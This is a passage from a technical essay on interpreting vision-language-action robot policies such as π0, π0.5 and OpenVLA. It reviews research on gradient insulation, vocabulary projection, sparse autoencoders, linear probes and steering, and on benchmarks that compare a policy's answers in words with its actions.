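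The expert's access to each layer is also narrow. According to Driess and colleagues, every backbone position supplies one key and one value per layer, with 256 numbers each. The expert therefore receives at most 512 numbers from a state of 2,048, so at least 1,536 directions at any one layer have no direct effect on it there, apart from normalisation. Each layer has its own key and value matrices, so the directions that affect the expert can differ between layers.

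Answering and acting can also use features at different token positions. To answer a question, the model applies the unembedding at the position where it predicts the next word. The action expert attends to all the image patches and instruction words. The model is never trained to output a word at an image patch, so the features at the patch showing the dirty cup can be useful to later positions without resembling the unembedding vector for "dirty".

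*From Pixels to Actions* (2026) provides some evidence that the choice of backbone layers matters. Its policies have a 40-layer backbone and a 28-layer expert, and each expert layer uses the keys and values of one chosen backbone layer. With the backbone frozen, success on LIBERO was 90.9% when the expert used layers spread across the backbone and 86.7% when it used only the last 28. The experimenters also replaced the keys and values at one expert layer with those from a different scene and task. Replacing the wrist camera's information had the most effect around layers 6 to 10, while replacing the instruction's had the most effect at layer 0, with a smaller rise near layer 17. If layer 0 corresponds to the start of the backbone, its keys and values contain little more than the words of the instruction, so the expert may be doing much of the interpretation itself.

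Whether language and control can separate by layer depends on the model's design. In Singh's version, the expert attends only to the backbone's final layer, so the two would have to separate by direction, position or input.

The third form of separation depends on the input. A web question usually comes with one picture, while a robot prompt has several camera views, an instruction and often the robot's joint positions written as numbers. A network can easily distinguish the two and activate different features for each. The features that answer "which cup is dirty?" might hardly be active when the instruction is to pick up the dirty cup.

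The same direction can also have different meanings for questions and instructions. The first number in the example could encode "dirty" when the prompt is a question and the distance to the gripper when it is an instruction. A researcher who compared only the directions would find complete overlap between these two unrelated features. To show that features are shared, the researcher also needs to compare what they represent on the same inputs.

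### What the training loss asks for

Driess and colleagues train the backbone and expert with a single loss. Slightly simplified, it is:

L = average of { −Σⱼ Mⱼ · log p(yⱼ₊₁ | x₁, …, xⱼ) + α · m · ‖ω − a − f(aτ)‖² }

The average runs over training examples, noise levels and random noise. In the first term, p is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token yⱼ₊₁, given everything up to position j. The mask Mⱼ is 1 where the model should predict a token and 0 elsewhere, such as within the question. The tokens y include ordinary text and FAST tokens, so the model learns to answer "left" and to predict a movement in tokens through the same term and the same unembedding.

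The second term is the same flow-matching error as in π0, where a is the chunk of real actions, ω is the noise, aτ is the mixture of the two and f is the expert's prediction. The target ω − a differs from the one given for π0 above only in sign. The mask m is 1 for robot examples and 0 for web examples, and α sets how much the flow-matching error counts.

Both terms depend only on outputs, so they permit all three forms of separation. On a web example, m is 0 and the movement is irrelevant. On a robot example, the policy must get the movement and its FAST tokens right, but usually doesn't have to describe the scene. The team also included some robot examples with a written description of what the robot should do next. On these, the policy must produce both words and actions from the same images, but it can still use different features for each.

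### What gradient insulation blocks

Gradient insulation changes the attention step. Driess and colleagues write b for the backbone and a for the action expert, with Q, K and V for queries, keys and values. The backbone's own positions use ordinary attention:

P_bb = softmax(Q_b K_bᵀ + A)

E_b = P_bb V_b

P_bb contains the attention weights, and A is a mask that is 0 where one position may attend to another and −∞ where it may not. E_b is the resulting mixture of values. For the expert's positions, the equations are:

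(P_ab, P_aa) = softmax((Q_a sg(K_b)ᵀ, Q_a K_aᵀ) + A)

E_a = P_ab sg(V_b) + P_aa V_a

The expert divides its attention between the backbone's positions (P_ab) and its own (P_aa), then combines the values from both. The stop-gradient operator, sg, leaves a number unchanged when the policy runs but treats it as a constant when training computes the weight updates.

For example, suppose the backbone multiplies an input of 1 by a weight of 2, and the expert multiplies the result by 3 to get 6. The correct output is 12. Ordinary training would raise both weights. With sg around the backbone's output, training can raise only the expert's weight, which has to go from 3 to 6.

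Choghari and colleagues show from the derivatives that the movement error has zero gradient for every backbone weight. They also point out that for any set of weights, the policy computes the same movements with or without insulation, so insulation only affects what the weights become during training.

An insulated backbone still learns about control, because the FAST loss trains it to predict movements. Driess and colleagues say that insulation makes sense only if the backbone has this training. FAST positions attend to the image and instruction positions, so the backbone has to encode at those positions whatever the movement depends on. The expert attends to the same positions, but the attention mask stops it from attending to the FAST tokens and simply decoding the movement from them. The policy did worse when the team replaced FAST with the simpler method of one token per number, but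 it still did better than a policy trained on continuous actions alone.

Other teams schedule this differently. Stulp and colleagues describe π0.6 as learning from FAST tokens and continuous actions in a single phase. In *LabVLA*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026) first train a Qwen3-VL backbone on FAST tokens, then attach an insulated expert. In both cases the backbone learns features for control.

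Every FAST token has its own row in the unembedding, so features for control must affect the unembedding's output at the positions where the model predicts FAST tokens. A logit lens may well return high scores at those positions, but the scores would be for tokens that stand for pieces of compressed movement, not for readable words.

The expert's own weights are even less connected to words. They start from random values, and no term in the loss multiplies the expert's states by the unembedding, so training does not specifically push any direction inside the expert to correspond to "dirty" or "left". An insulated expert has to work with the features that the token losses have put in the backbone, but these include features for both text and FAST tokens, and the expert can use either.

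### Reasons to expect some sharing

Although the loss permits separate features for the two tasks, training may still favour shared ones, partly because both tasks have to use the same weights and the same 2,048 numbers. This limit on capacity is probably not a strong constraint. In a middle layer of PaliGemma 2, Singh found that 20 directions accounted for over 92% of the energy in the gradient from robot movements, against about 38% for question answering. If control needs comparatively few directions, the backbone may have room for them without reusing those for language.

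Singh goes further and concludes that the subspaces for control and meaning are nearly perpendicular, because the average cosine between two gradients was 0.008. This is weak evidence for separate features. The gradients describe changes to the weights, not directions in a hidden state. One of them came from a penalty that pulls the average and spread of the model's activations back to their original values, not from training on question answering. In a space with millions of dimensions, two directions are usually close to perpendicular anyway.

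A better reason to expect sharing is that the language features exist before robot training starts. The pretrained backbone can already recognise a dirty cup, and gradient descent adjusts existing weights, so connecting the arm to the existing dirty-cup feature is probably easier than learning another one from robot demonstrations.

To act on objects that never appear in the robot data, a policy may have to use what it learned from pretraining or web data. Driess and colleagues told a mobile robot to move such objects from a kitchen counter into an open drawer. Policies co-trained on web data went for the right object more often. The robot data could not have taught the policy which object a word referred to, so it must have learned this from pretraining or the web data, and that knowledge must have influenced how the arm moved.

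I think this is the best evidence in their paper for shared features, but it only concerns how the policy chooses the object. Once the policy has located the object, it could use features created by robot training to work out the distance to the gripper and the angle of the fingers, and those features might not be readable in words.

### Frozen, insulated and coupled backbones

Freezing the backbone is the simplest way to keep its question-answering ability, because its VQA score doesn't change. Driess and colleagues report 0% performance for this approach in tests where robots had to put items in a drawer and fold shirts. A policy can therefore keep its full VQA score and still fail at robot tasks.

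Results from other teams suggest that this depends on the task and on what the developers train around the frozen model:

- In *MAPS* (2025), freezing the language part of the backbone gave almost no success on SimplerEnv and cut success on LIBERO by up to 60%.
- *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (2026) found that a small action head could not decode useful actions from frozen features, while a larger diffusion expert had limited success.
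- *VLA-Adapter* (2025) reports a policy that works with a frozen backbone. It adds trainable tokens to the input, which take part in attention and can learn to collect what the movement needs.
- The frozen policy in *From Pixels to Actions* reached 90.9% on LIBERO, as described above.

A frozen backbone can contain a good deal of information useful for control, at least in simulation, but a simple readout can't always extract it. The successful policies use features that existed before the expert's training. Their success doesn't show that those features are readable in words, since the expert can combine keys and values from many layers in ways unrelated to the unembedding.

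Insulation lets the backbone learn from tokens, and Driess and colleagues found that it made robots better at following instructions. In one example, a robot running π0 was told to put a spoon in a bin but picked up a piece of trash, while the insulated policy moved the spoon. On the drawer task, in a kitchen absent from the training data, policies followed instructions less well if the expert's gradients had reached the backbone. The team ran ten episodes per task for each policy. Coupled policies also followed instructions well when they trained on web data.

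The team attribute this to an expert that starts with random weights and damages pretrained knowledge. Another comparison supports this explanation: the policy followed instructions better than π0 when the backbone's own weights generated the continuous movements, so that only a small projection started from scratch. But better instruction following is compatible with both shared and separate features. Insulation might preserve the features that steer the arm, or a clear encoding of the instruction that separate control features then use.

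It is also unclear how well these policies could answer questions. Driess and colleagues trained on several VQA datasets but report no VQA scores in the paper or its appendix, so their claims about retained knowledge rest on the robots' behavior. Singh tested a small version of the same recipe without web data. It scored 59.6% on OK-VQA, compared with 57.4% for ordinary fine-tuning and 60.2% for the original model. That experiment included no robot trials, real or simulated. Neither paper measures question answering and instruction following in the same policy.

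Choghari and colleagues tested insulation independently on a two-armed robot. They also varied subtask training, in which the policy learns from short descriptions of each step, such as picking up a plate, and learns to write the next one itself. Each policy attempted six tasks 25 times:

| | Insulated | Coupled |
|---|---|---|
| With subtask training | 28.0% | 24.7% |
| Without subtask training | 26.0% | 17.3% |

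Each figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 percentage points, so the benefit of insulation is fairly uncertain, especially with subtask training. By contrast, in *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, the coupled policies usually did better than the insulated ones, both at driving and with simulated robot arms.

Subtask training had a much clearer effect in another of Choghari and colleagues' tests, which used coupled policies. The robot had to put a donut in the left, middle or right bin. It succeeded in all 25 trials with subtask training but only 32% of the time without it, about what guessing would give, and every failure was a donut in the wrong bin. The experiment doesn't separate two possible explanations. Learning to write words like "left" may have given the arm a feature it could use. But subtask training also labelled the robot's movements with a specific description of each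 step instead of one description of a long task, so the arm may have learned what "left" means directly from those better-labelled movements.

Even with insulation and web data, the policies Driess and colleagues trained sometimes ignored instructions. The team attribute this to correlations in the training data. Insulation can't remove those correlations, because the FAST loss trains the backbone on the same demonstrations.

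## Reading the control computation with vocabulary projection, probes and sparse autoencoders

Training doesn't determine whether a policy controls the robot with its language features or with other features, so researchers have to look inside trained policies to find out. The most direct way to look for words there is vocabulary projection, which takes a vector from inside the network and lists the words whose scores it would raise.

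### From a feed-forward step to a list of words

Besides attention, each transformer layer has a feed-forward step, which works on one position at a time. It turns the hidden state x into thousands of activations and uses them as weights in a sum:

FFN(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · wᵢ

Here fᵢ(x) is the i-th activation, a single number that depends on the input. The value vector wᵢ is a fixed row of the layer's output matrix. The layer adds the sum to the residual stream, so each value vector has the same dimension as a hidden state. A researcher can multiply it by the unembedding matrix to score every token and see which score highest.

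In the toy policy with four numbers and separate readouts, vocabulary projection gives "left" as the top word for the value vector (2, 0, 0, 0). The value vector (0, 0, 2, 0) moves the arm 2 cm to the right for each unit of activation, but vocabulary projection gives both words a score of zero, so it doesn't reveal this effect.

The logit lens applies the same multiplication to a hidden state at one moment. Projecting value vectors needs only the weights, so a researcher can do it without a robot or images. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that the logit lens relies on the assumption that vectors from the middle of the network are in the format the output layer uses. Projecting value vectors relies on the same assumption.

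### Word-like vectors in policies that output only actions

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) projected the value vectors of OpenVLA and π0-FAST onto the vocabulary. Both policies produce movements as tokens and have no action expert. To see what robot training had changed, the team sampled ten random value vectors from each of PaliGemma's 18 layers and ten from each layer of π0-FAST. They counted a vector as patterned if at least four of its top 30 tokens had something in common. They separated patterns of meaning from patterns of spelling, such as words with the same first three letters. Patterned vectors were about equally common in the two models.

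One vector in layer 15 of the robot policy has "tough", "strength" and "toughness" among its top tokens. Another, in layer 18, has the given names "javier", "jorge", "alberto" and "felipe". Given names are of little use for controlling a robot arm, so this vector is most likely still readable because nothing in robot training required it to change. A count of readable vectors therefore partly measures what remains from pretraining, whether or not the policy uses it to move.

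The count is also rough. It depends on people's judgement of what counts as a pattern, and with 180 vectors per model, a difference of several percentage points could easily go unnoticed.

Action tokens made up at least a few percent of the top 100 tokens of value vectors in every layer of both policies, and were most common in the last layer. Häon and colleagues infer that these policies compute movements from the earliest layers, with no sharp switch from language to control. They estimate that training repurposed fewer than a quarter of the feed-forward neurons to predict actions. When they compared π0-FAST with a version fine-tuned on DROID, a large set of real robot recordings, nearly all the biggest changes involved action tokens. Common words from the DROID instructions became 1.2 times as frequent.

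Each OpenVLA action token stands for a number, so a person can at least see that one "up" vector also favours a movement value of 0.428. Most people could not interpret a list of π0-FAST's action tokens.

### Steering with "fast", "slow", "high" and "low"

To test whether the readable vectors matter for control, Häon and colleagues chose groups of them by their top words and held their activations at a constant value while the policy ran. In OpenVLA, on the ten tasks of LIBERO-Long, fixing the "fast" groups made the gripper move 27.73% further on average than fixing the "slow" groups. The difference reached 148.54% in some settings, and effect sizes ranged from almost nothing (about 0.09) to large (1.42).

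"Up" groups from the second half of the network moved the gripper far more than groups from the first half (0.086 against 0.007 on the team's displacement measure). Groups drawn from all layers moved it slightly more than those from the second half (0.098).

The team then fine-tuned π0-FAST for a real UR5 arm on two tasks. In one, the demonstrators carried a toy penguin to a basket at a low, medium or high height. In the other, they carried a toy seal to a plate at different speeds. The training instructions never mentioned height or speed, so they could not have taught the model to link the word "low" with a low path. In each test, the team raised the activations of six vectors associated with relevant words and compared the result with no intervention, with raising six random vectors, and with adding the word to the instruction.

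The "low" vectors produced the lowest paths and the "slow" vectors the slowest movements. Results with the "high" and "fast" vectors were about the same as with no intervention. Random vectors also changed little, and adding words to the instruction had a weaker effect than steering. However, the added words made the instructions odd ("low place penguin in basket"), and the random baseline used a single draw of six vectors throughout. In the speed test, the robot carried out only the unmodified policy's movements, so the "slow" result measures what the steered policy would have done next at each step.

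Some of the steering may also have bypassed the concepts. One of the six "slow" vectors has four action tokens among its top ten tokens, and one "fast" vector has two, so raising either vector may directly raise the scores of particular movements. This explanation fits "low" less well, because none of its six vectors has an action token in its top ten.

Two other teams have since tried the method on π0.5, which does have an action expert. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) told a real robot to "approach the chips" and raised six backbone vectors for red or six for yellow. Over ten runs per condition, the results overlapped with those for random vectors, and naming the colour in the instruction worked better. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues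 (2026) used value vectors as a baseline for controlling how high the robot lifted an object. The vectors kept the lift below 10 cm in about 74% of runs but never got it above 20 cm.

That is the same lopsided result as on the UR5, where "low" worked and "high" didn't. Häon and colleagues suggest that their model may already have represented its normal path as high. Alternatively, disturbing a policy may tend to make its movements smaller, whatever the vectors mean. The results with random vectors are evidence against this, but ruling it out would take many random draws.

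Even so, these experiments are the strongest evidence that word-like features can take part in control. They also indicate that a policy can keep features people can read as words without keeping its question-answering score. Aissi and colleagues measured 9.9% on VQAv2 for a version of π0-FAST, yet π0-FAST has readable vectors about as often as PaliGemma does, and some of them affect how the arm moves.

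The experiments don't establish whether the policy ordinarily uses those features. Fixing an activation at 10 shows that later layers respond to the vector, but in normal operation the activation might stay near zero, and the policy might control its speed by other means.

### Why projection loses its meaning in an action expert

Vocabulary projection works on OpenVLA and π0-FAST because their movements leave the network through the unembedding. *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, treats this as one of seven conveniences that interpretability tools inherited from language models. It sorts VLAs into seven types of architecture and finds that each type lacks between two and six of the seven. Five of them, applied to a policy like π0, look like this:

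| Convenience in a language model | Situation in a policy like π0 |
|---|---|
| One residual stream | The backbone and the expert each have their own, with 2,048 and 1,024 numbers |
| One unembedding | The backbone has one, but the expert's last step outputs directions of movement |
| Layers that are all alike | Backbone and expert layers differ in width and in what they attend to |
| One forward pass per output | The expert runs ten times for each chunk of movements, starting from noise |
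| A target token to check against | Many slightly different movements can be right, and success shows only later |

The *Guide* warns that tools still produce plausible numbers when a model lacks a convenient property they depend on. For example, if a researcher uses a learned translation to apply the unembedding to the expert's states, some word will always rank highest. If the state encodes how fast to close the gripper, that word might reflect only the translation.

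Jin and colleagues point out that π0.5 discards the backbone's final output during control. The unembedding was made to read that output, so a logit lens applied there would show words decoded from a state that cannot affect the arm.

Multiplying a feature from one of the expert's late layers by the expert's output map would give a movement, such as a shift to the left, that a person could read in centimetres or joint angles. The result would be less clear for features from early layers and at early denoising steps, when the movement is still mostly noise.

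### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder finds features without using any vocabulary. It is a small network that learns to rebuild hidden states from a limited number of ingredients:

h ≈ Σᵢ zᵢ · dᵢ

Each feature has a direction, dᵢ, and zᵢ is how strongly the feature is active. Only a few dozen of the zᵢ can be nonzero at once, which pushes the autoencoder towards directions that each stand for something recurrent. A person then works out what a feature stands for by watching what the robot is doing when the feature is active.

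Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on π0.5 and OpenVLA. They randomly sampled 20 features from each of six layers (two from π0.5 trained on LIBERO, two from π0.5 trained on DROID and two from OpenVLA). They judged 95 of the 120 features interpretable, meaning that the feature's activity lined up consistently with a recognisable event or visual state.

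Most of the features the team could interpret were memorised. A feature that stays on throughout one particular office scene is one example, and it reveals little about how the robot grasps anything. The team labelled 15 general and 15 memorised features by hand for each dataset and trained a classifier on them to sort the rest. In layer 5 of the backbone, it classed 32 of 2,044 features as general for LIBERO and 104 of 2,046 for DROID, which has far more varied scenes. These counts are probably too low, since the classifier labelled one feature as memorised because it came on only once per episode, even though it was active at the start of 73% of episodes.

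The general features seem to correspond to stages of a task. F128 becomes active when the gripper is above the object it is about to grasp, and F1902 is active while the robot carries the object to its goal. Swann and colleagues tested each feature on three simulated tasks by adding its direction to the backbone's states. When they added F128, the robot went to the object and hovered above it without picking it up. When they added F1902, the robot skipped the grasp and went straight to the goal, once pushing a basket out of the way.

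Other features that looked just as clear had weak or unpredictable effects when the team steered with them. So even a label that fits the video perfectly is poor evidence that the feature controls what the label describes.

The autoencoders also worked on the action expert, where features switched on and off in distinct phases separated by grasps. The team interpret these features as characteristic directions of motion. They found the same structure in the LIBERO and DROID versions, although one outputs gripper positions and the other joint positions. The later backbone layers resembled the expert, as one would expect if training on action tokens had put control features there.

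Robot training seems to have created at least some of this structure. PaliGemma uses a SigLIP vision encoder, and when the team trained an autoencoder on a version of SigLIP that had not been trained on robot data, the autoencoder's features did not correspond to grasps and placements. This comparison doesn't rule out that PaliGemma's language layers already had such features, since SigLIP is only the visual part of the model.

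Gradient insulation may help a little to keep features general. The classifier's median probability that a feature was general was 0.206 for an insulated DROID policy and between 0.179 and 0.190 for others at different stages of ordinary training. Swann and colleagues call these shifts subtle and want a more rigorous test.

For the main results, they averaged the hidden states over all positions before training the autoencoder. With about 768 image positions, a feature present only at the word "dirty" would contribute roughly an eight-hundredth of the average, so the method is poorly suited to finding language features. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* also points out that averaging can destroy information the actions depend on, even when the autoencoder rebuilds its input well.

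### Removing features to see what breaks

Jin and colleagues avoided the averaging and trained autoencoders on the states at individual positions. They also chose features by the robot's behaviour. Their software compresses the gripper's path into a few key points joined by straight lines, groups similar moments such as grasps and releases, and scores each feature by whether its activity spikes or switches at those moments. They then set the best-scoring features to zero, one at a time, and ran the robot on LIBERO:

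| Where the feature was | No intervention | Top event features removed | Random features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | 96.7–96.8% | 94.2–96.0% | 95.8–96.3% |
| π0.5 action expert, four layers | 96.4% | 0.0–15.2% | 73.0–95.7% |

The figures are success rates averaged over several features, each tested in a separate run. In OpenVLA, the choice of feature clearly mattered. In π0.5's expert, removing almost any highly active feature severely reduced success. Jin and colleagues found that features chosen for one task reduced success nearly as much on another, which they interpret as broad sensitivity. The features matter for moving the arm at all, so the experiment doesn't show that any of them represents "grasp" or "release".

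The backbone's features do affect control, despite the result in the middle row. Removing 16 random active features at once from the first backbone layer cut success on LIBERO-Goal from 97.8% to 8.0% and lowered success on the other three suites by 15 to 46 points. LIBERO-Goal depends most on the instruction, so lost instruction information is a plausible cause, although the team didn't test for it. Removing 16 features from a layer near the end of the backbone had almost no effect, partly because fewer expert layers are left to receive the change.

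Some edits had milder and more informative effects. Multiplying one expert feature by 1.5 made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher on one task and succeed in all 30 trials. Editing another feature added 7.2 cm to the lift on a second task, and the robot succeeded in all 20 trials. The first feature came from the random sample rather than being selected by its score. Jin and colleagues say the meaning of individual features remains unclear, even where they can describe the effect.

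They also replaced OpenVLA's hidden states with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the robot continue. At layer 16, the reconstruction captured 99.9% of the variance, but the success rate fell from 68% to zero. Small errors changed which action token the policy chose, and robots typically stalled. The remaining 0.1%, which none of the labelled features covers, therefore contained part of what this policy needed to move. In π0.5, the same replacement left the success rate at 95% or more in every layer tested.

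### Linear observers and controllers

When researchers already know what they want to read, they can train a probe for it. Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted linear probes, which they call observers, to the averaged backbone states of OpenVLA, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5:

ξ̂ = Wᵀx + b

The estimate ξ̂ might be of the gripper's height or its next sideways movement. R² measures the observers' accuracy, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. Observers recovered the gripper's position with an R² of 0.81 to 1.00 and its orientation with 0.53 to 0.99. They were much less accurate for upcoming movements, especially in recordings of real robots.

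The scores for position are less impressive than they look, because some of these policies receive the robot's position as an input and an observer may be reading it back. OpenVLA gets only an image and an instruction, so its observers can't read the position back from an input. In their ICML abstract, Buurmeijer and colleagues described action features in OpenVLA as hard to recover linearly. But in their fuller analysis, they found usable information in both kinds of architecture and a larger gap between simulated and real data than between architectures.

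The team then used the observers to steer. If the estimate is outside the range they want, they add the smallest vector u that brings it to the nearest limit c:

u = (c − ξ̂) · W / ‖W‖²

For example, for a two-number state with W = (3, 4), an estimate of 15 and an upper limit of 10, u = −5 · (3, 4) / 25 = (−0.6, −0.8). This changes the estimate by 3 × (−0.6) + 4 × (−0.8) = −5. The software adds u at every position in the layer unless the estimate is already in range.

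By construction this controls the estimate. Whether it controls the robot is a separate matter, which Buurmeijer and colleagues tested with π0.5 in 100 simulated runs for the wine bottle and 50 real runs for each of the other tasks:

| Desired behaviour | Unmodified policy | Changed instruction | Value vectors | Linear controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle at its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
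| Grasp a mug of coffee by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose a banana over a metal fork for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl over a plastic one for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The value vectors the team chose by their associated words worked very well on the bowl task but made performance worse on the bottle task. Directions fitted to the robot's behaviour helped on every task, though not in every run. The backbone therefore contains directions that influence how π0.5 grasps a mug, and using labelled examples was a more reliable way to find them than using the vocabulary. Nobody has measured how much these directions overlap with the ones that put "handle" or "banana" into an answer, so they could be partly the same.

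### Reading the expert to predict failures

Buurmeijer and colleagues left out the action expert, but Yang and Mokalla probed it in *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They recorded activations in π0.5's expert during LIBERO tasks and trained probes to read the direction of the action and the state of the gripper. They then used summaries of the probes' outputs and of where the expert attended in the images to predict whether an episode would fail. The action-direction probe's confidence was the best predictor. The attention summaries also helped, and the gripper probes were weaker.

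This information comes from a part of the policy that has no vocabulary. An overseer could use it to stop a robot before it drops a cup, without knowing any words that the network associates with what it is doing. Together with the motion phases that Swann and colleagues found in the expert, this information shows that people can read some control features as directions, heights and stages of a grasp, even when those features are separate from language.

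*FailPatch* (2026) suggests that such readings can add information beyond what the robot's commands show. Its probe distinguished the parts of failed runs before and after things went wrong. Its balanced accuracy was 0.74 when it used the hidden states behind the action and 0.62 when it used the predicted action itself (chance is 0.5).

### What a probe's accuracy is worth

A probe with 2,048 inputs has 2,048 weights to adjust. Given a few hundred training frames, it can fit almost any labels, even random ones, so accuracy on the training data means little. One control is to shuffle the labels, train the probe again and test it on new data. If it still beats chance, something is wrong with the test. *FailPatch* repeated this control ten times. It also kept all the frames from each run together when dividing the data, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and separating them would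 put near-copies of training frames in the test data.

Yang and Mokalla used random labels for a slightly different purpose, to check whether unfamiliar situations alone could explain why a probe's low confidence predicts failure. An unfamiliar situation might make any probe less confident, whatever it was trained to read, and probably makes failure more likely. If so, a probe trained on meaningless labels would predict failure too. They found that meaningful direction labels were important to the signal, which suggests that it depends on information about movement.

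Shuffling the labels would not expose one confound in *FailPatch*. The "after" frames always come later in a run than the "before" frames, so a probe could score well partly by detecting how much time has passed. Shuffled labels would destroy that cue along with the intended signal. A probe for elapsed time, or a comparison with successful runs at the same moment, would be a better check.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) trained probes on backbone states to predict the type of failure. On a real robot, the probe beat a baseline that always guessed the most common type. The margin was 171% on training tasks but only 8% on new ones, so much of what the probe had learned was evidently specific to the training tasks.

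None of these controls shows that the policy uses the information the probe reads. The camera image contains the position of the dirty cup, so the hidden states probably contain some trace of it even if the arm always goes left, wherever the cup is. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports a case in which internal states distinguished prompts with 99.3% accuracy while the robot's behaviour stayed the same. A policy may also rely on a combination of features that no linear probe can detect.

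Steering along the probe's direction gets closer to an answer. Buurmeijer and colleagues did this with π0 and π0-FAST, and stronger pushes along the direction for vertical movement generally produced larger changes in the commanded movement. But a push can also change other features that correlate with height in the training data, and it may put the network into states it never reaches on its own. Activation patching reduces the second risk because it copies in a value that the network produced in another scene.

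## Asking the same question in words and through action

A behavioural test can address part of the problem without examining the network's internals. For example, an experimenter shows the policy pictures of a clean cup and a dirty cup and asks which cup is dirty. The experimenter then lays the same pictures on a table and instructs the policy to put an object on the picture of the dirty cup. If the policy answers correctly but moves the arm to the clean cup, it has information that it can use to answer the question but doesn't use to guide the arm.

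A mismatch between a policy's answer in words and its action is more informative than a match, because a match could come from shared features or from separate features that agree. The movement also has to be easy, because an arm that drops the object fails the test whatever information the policy encodes.

### A cube and two pictures

Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?*, built a benchmark called Act2Answer for the action half of this test. In each simulated episode, a robot arm faces a cube and two plates with pictures on them. The instruction might be to put the cube on the picture of the person smiling more, the drier grass or the sheep, and the arm answers by placing the cube.

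The team adapted the questions from five existing benchmarks. Some already consisted of two images and a comparison, so they needed little change. Others had one image and an open-ended answer, so the team added a second image that didn't contain the answer. The final set has 1,720 questions in 12 categories, with 70 about celebrities and 150 in each of the others. The robot attempts every question twice, for a total of 3,440 episodes. The images are swapped the second time, so a policy that always goes left scores 50%.

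The score, called the soft success rate, is the share of episodes in which the cube ends up close enough to the correct picture:

SR = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[ ‖pᵢ − pᵢ⁺‖ ≤ ε ]

Here pᵢ is the cube's final position in episode i, pᵢ⁺ is the centre of the correct picture, ε is the tolerance and N is the number of episodes. The bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The team treat a score as different from guessing only if it is further from 50% than

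Δ = 1.96 · √(0.25 / N)

This margin is 5.7 points for a category with 300 episodes and 8.3 points for the celebrities category, which has 140. The two versions of a question are not fully independent, so a more cautious margin for most categories is about 8 points. The team also reports dozens of scores, so a few would fall outside the narrower margin by chance.

A cube that lands on neither picture counts as a wrong answer. The published percentages don't separate these misses from wrong choices, so a low score may partly reflect poor aim. For example, one version of OpenVLA, which the team fine-tuned on a small pick-and-place dataset, scored 37% on telling the time. A policy could get the same score by choosing at random and missing both pictures in 26% of episodes.

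### Scores by category

The table shows results for six policies. SpatialVLA is another open VLA, and Magma is a model for multimodal agents trained on image-text and robot data together. The first column of scores is for text answers from Prismatic, the vision-language model that OpenVLA is built from.

| Category | Prismatic (text) | OpenVLA | π0 | SpatialVLA | InternVLA-M1 | Xiaomi | Magma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
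| Colour | 96% | 89% | 86% | 87% | 90% | 91% | 89% |
| Shape | 85% | 64% | 49% | 83% | 66% | 82% | 81% |
| Emotion | 82% | 48% | 51% | 47% | 53% | 63% | 72% |
| Attribute | 59% | 51% | 50% | 48% | 49% | 52% | 63% |
| State | 61% | 49% | 48% | 50% | 53% | 50% | 59% |
| Symmetry | 67% | 45% | 46% | 45% | 43% | 58% | 37% |
| Counting | 52% | 48% | 50% | 52% | 48% | 48% | 51% |
| Time | 96% | 49% | 48% | 46% | 49% | 52% | 77% |
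| Public information signs | 75% | 49% | 46% | 51% | 54% | 64% | 88% |
| Traffic signs | 76% | 46% | 48% | 57% | 53% | 57% | 80% |
| Celebrities | 99% | 50% | 38% | 55% | 52% | 68% | 94% |
| Living world | 82% | 52% | 45% | 49% | 58% | 56% | 77% |

Every policy managed colour, and all but π0 did better than chance on shape. Most were near chance on emotion and time. Magma was the clear exception, scoring 94% on celebrities and 88% on public information signs, but only 51% on counting.

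The counting result is weak evidence about a gap between words and action. The vision-language models that answered in text scored only 49 to 65% on counting, so the policies may have had no correct answer to act on. The result on time is stronger evidence, because Prismatic scored 96% in text and OpenVLA scored 49% through action.

Swapping the pictures showed that some policies mostly responded to position. SpatialVLA scored 90% on symmetry in one layout and 0% in the other, as it would if it nearly always went to the same side. InternVLA-M1 scored 87% and 20% on traffic signs. Magma scored 94% on celebrities in both layouts, which is much better evidence that it chose by the pictures.

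Even with such a simple movement, the scores depend on more than knowledge. Making the plates 40% larger lowered OpenVLA's score on colour from 89% to 71% and π0's from 86% to 67%, though the colours were no harder to tell apart.

### The text half of the comparison

Kachaev and colleagues report that source models beat the policies built from them by roughly 20 to 40 points in most categories. The gap between OpenVLA and Prismatic is in that range for half of the twelve categories, but it is 4 points on counting and 49 on celebrities.

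An earlier test, VL-Think, gave similar results for the same pair. In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) had a simulated arm place a carrot on one of several boards showing shapes, signs or symbols. They showed Prismatic the opening image of each scene and asked whether the named board was visible and where it was. OpenVLA did much worse than Prismatic in nearly every category, especially on traffic signs, arrows, public information and weather symbols. It scored about as well as Prismatic only on colour. The team suggest that robot data already teaches colour because it is useful for picking things up.

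In both studies, the text answers come from the source model, before any robot training. The gap between answers and actions therefore combines knowledge that robot training destroyed with knowledge that the policy kept but didn't use. Only the second kind bears on whether we can infer control from question answering. To separate the two, the experimenters would have to ask OpenVLA itself the text questions.

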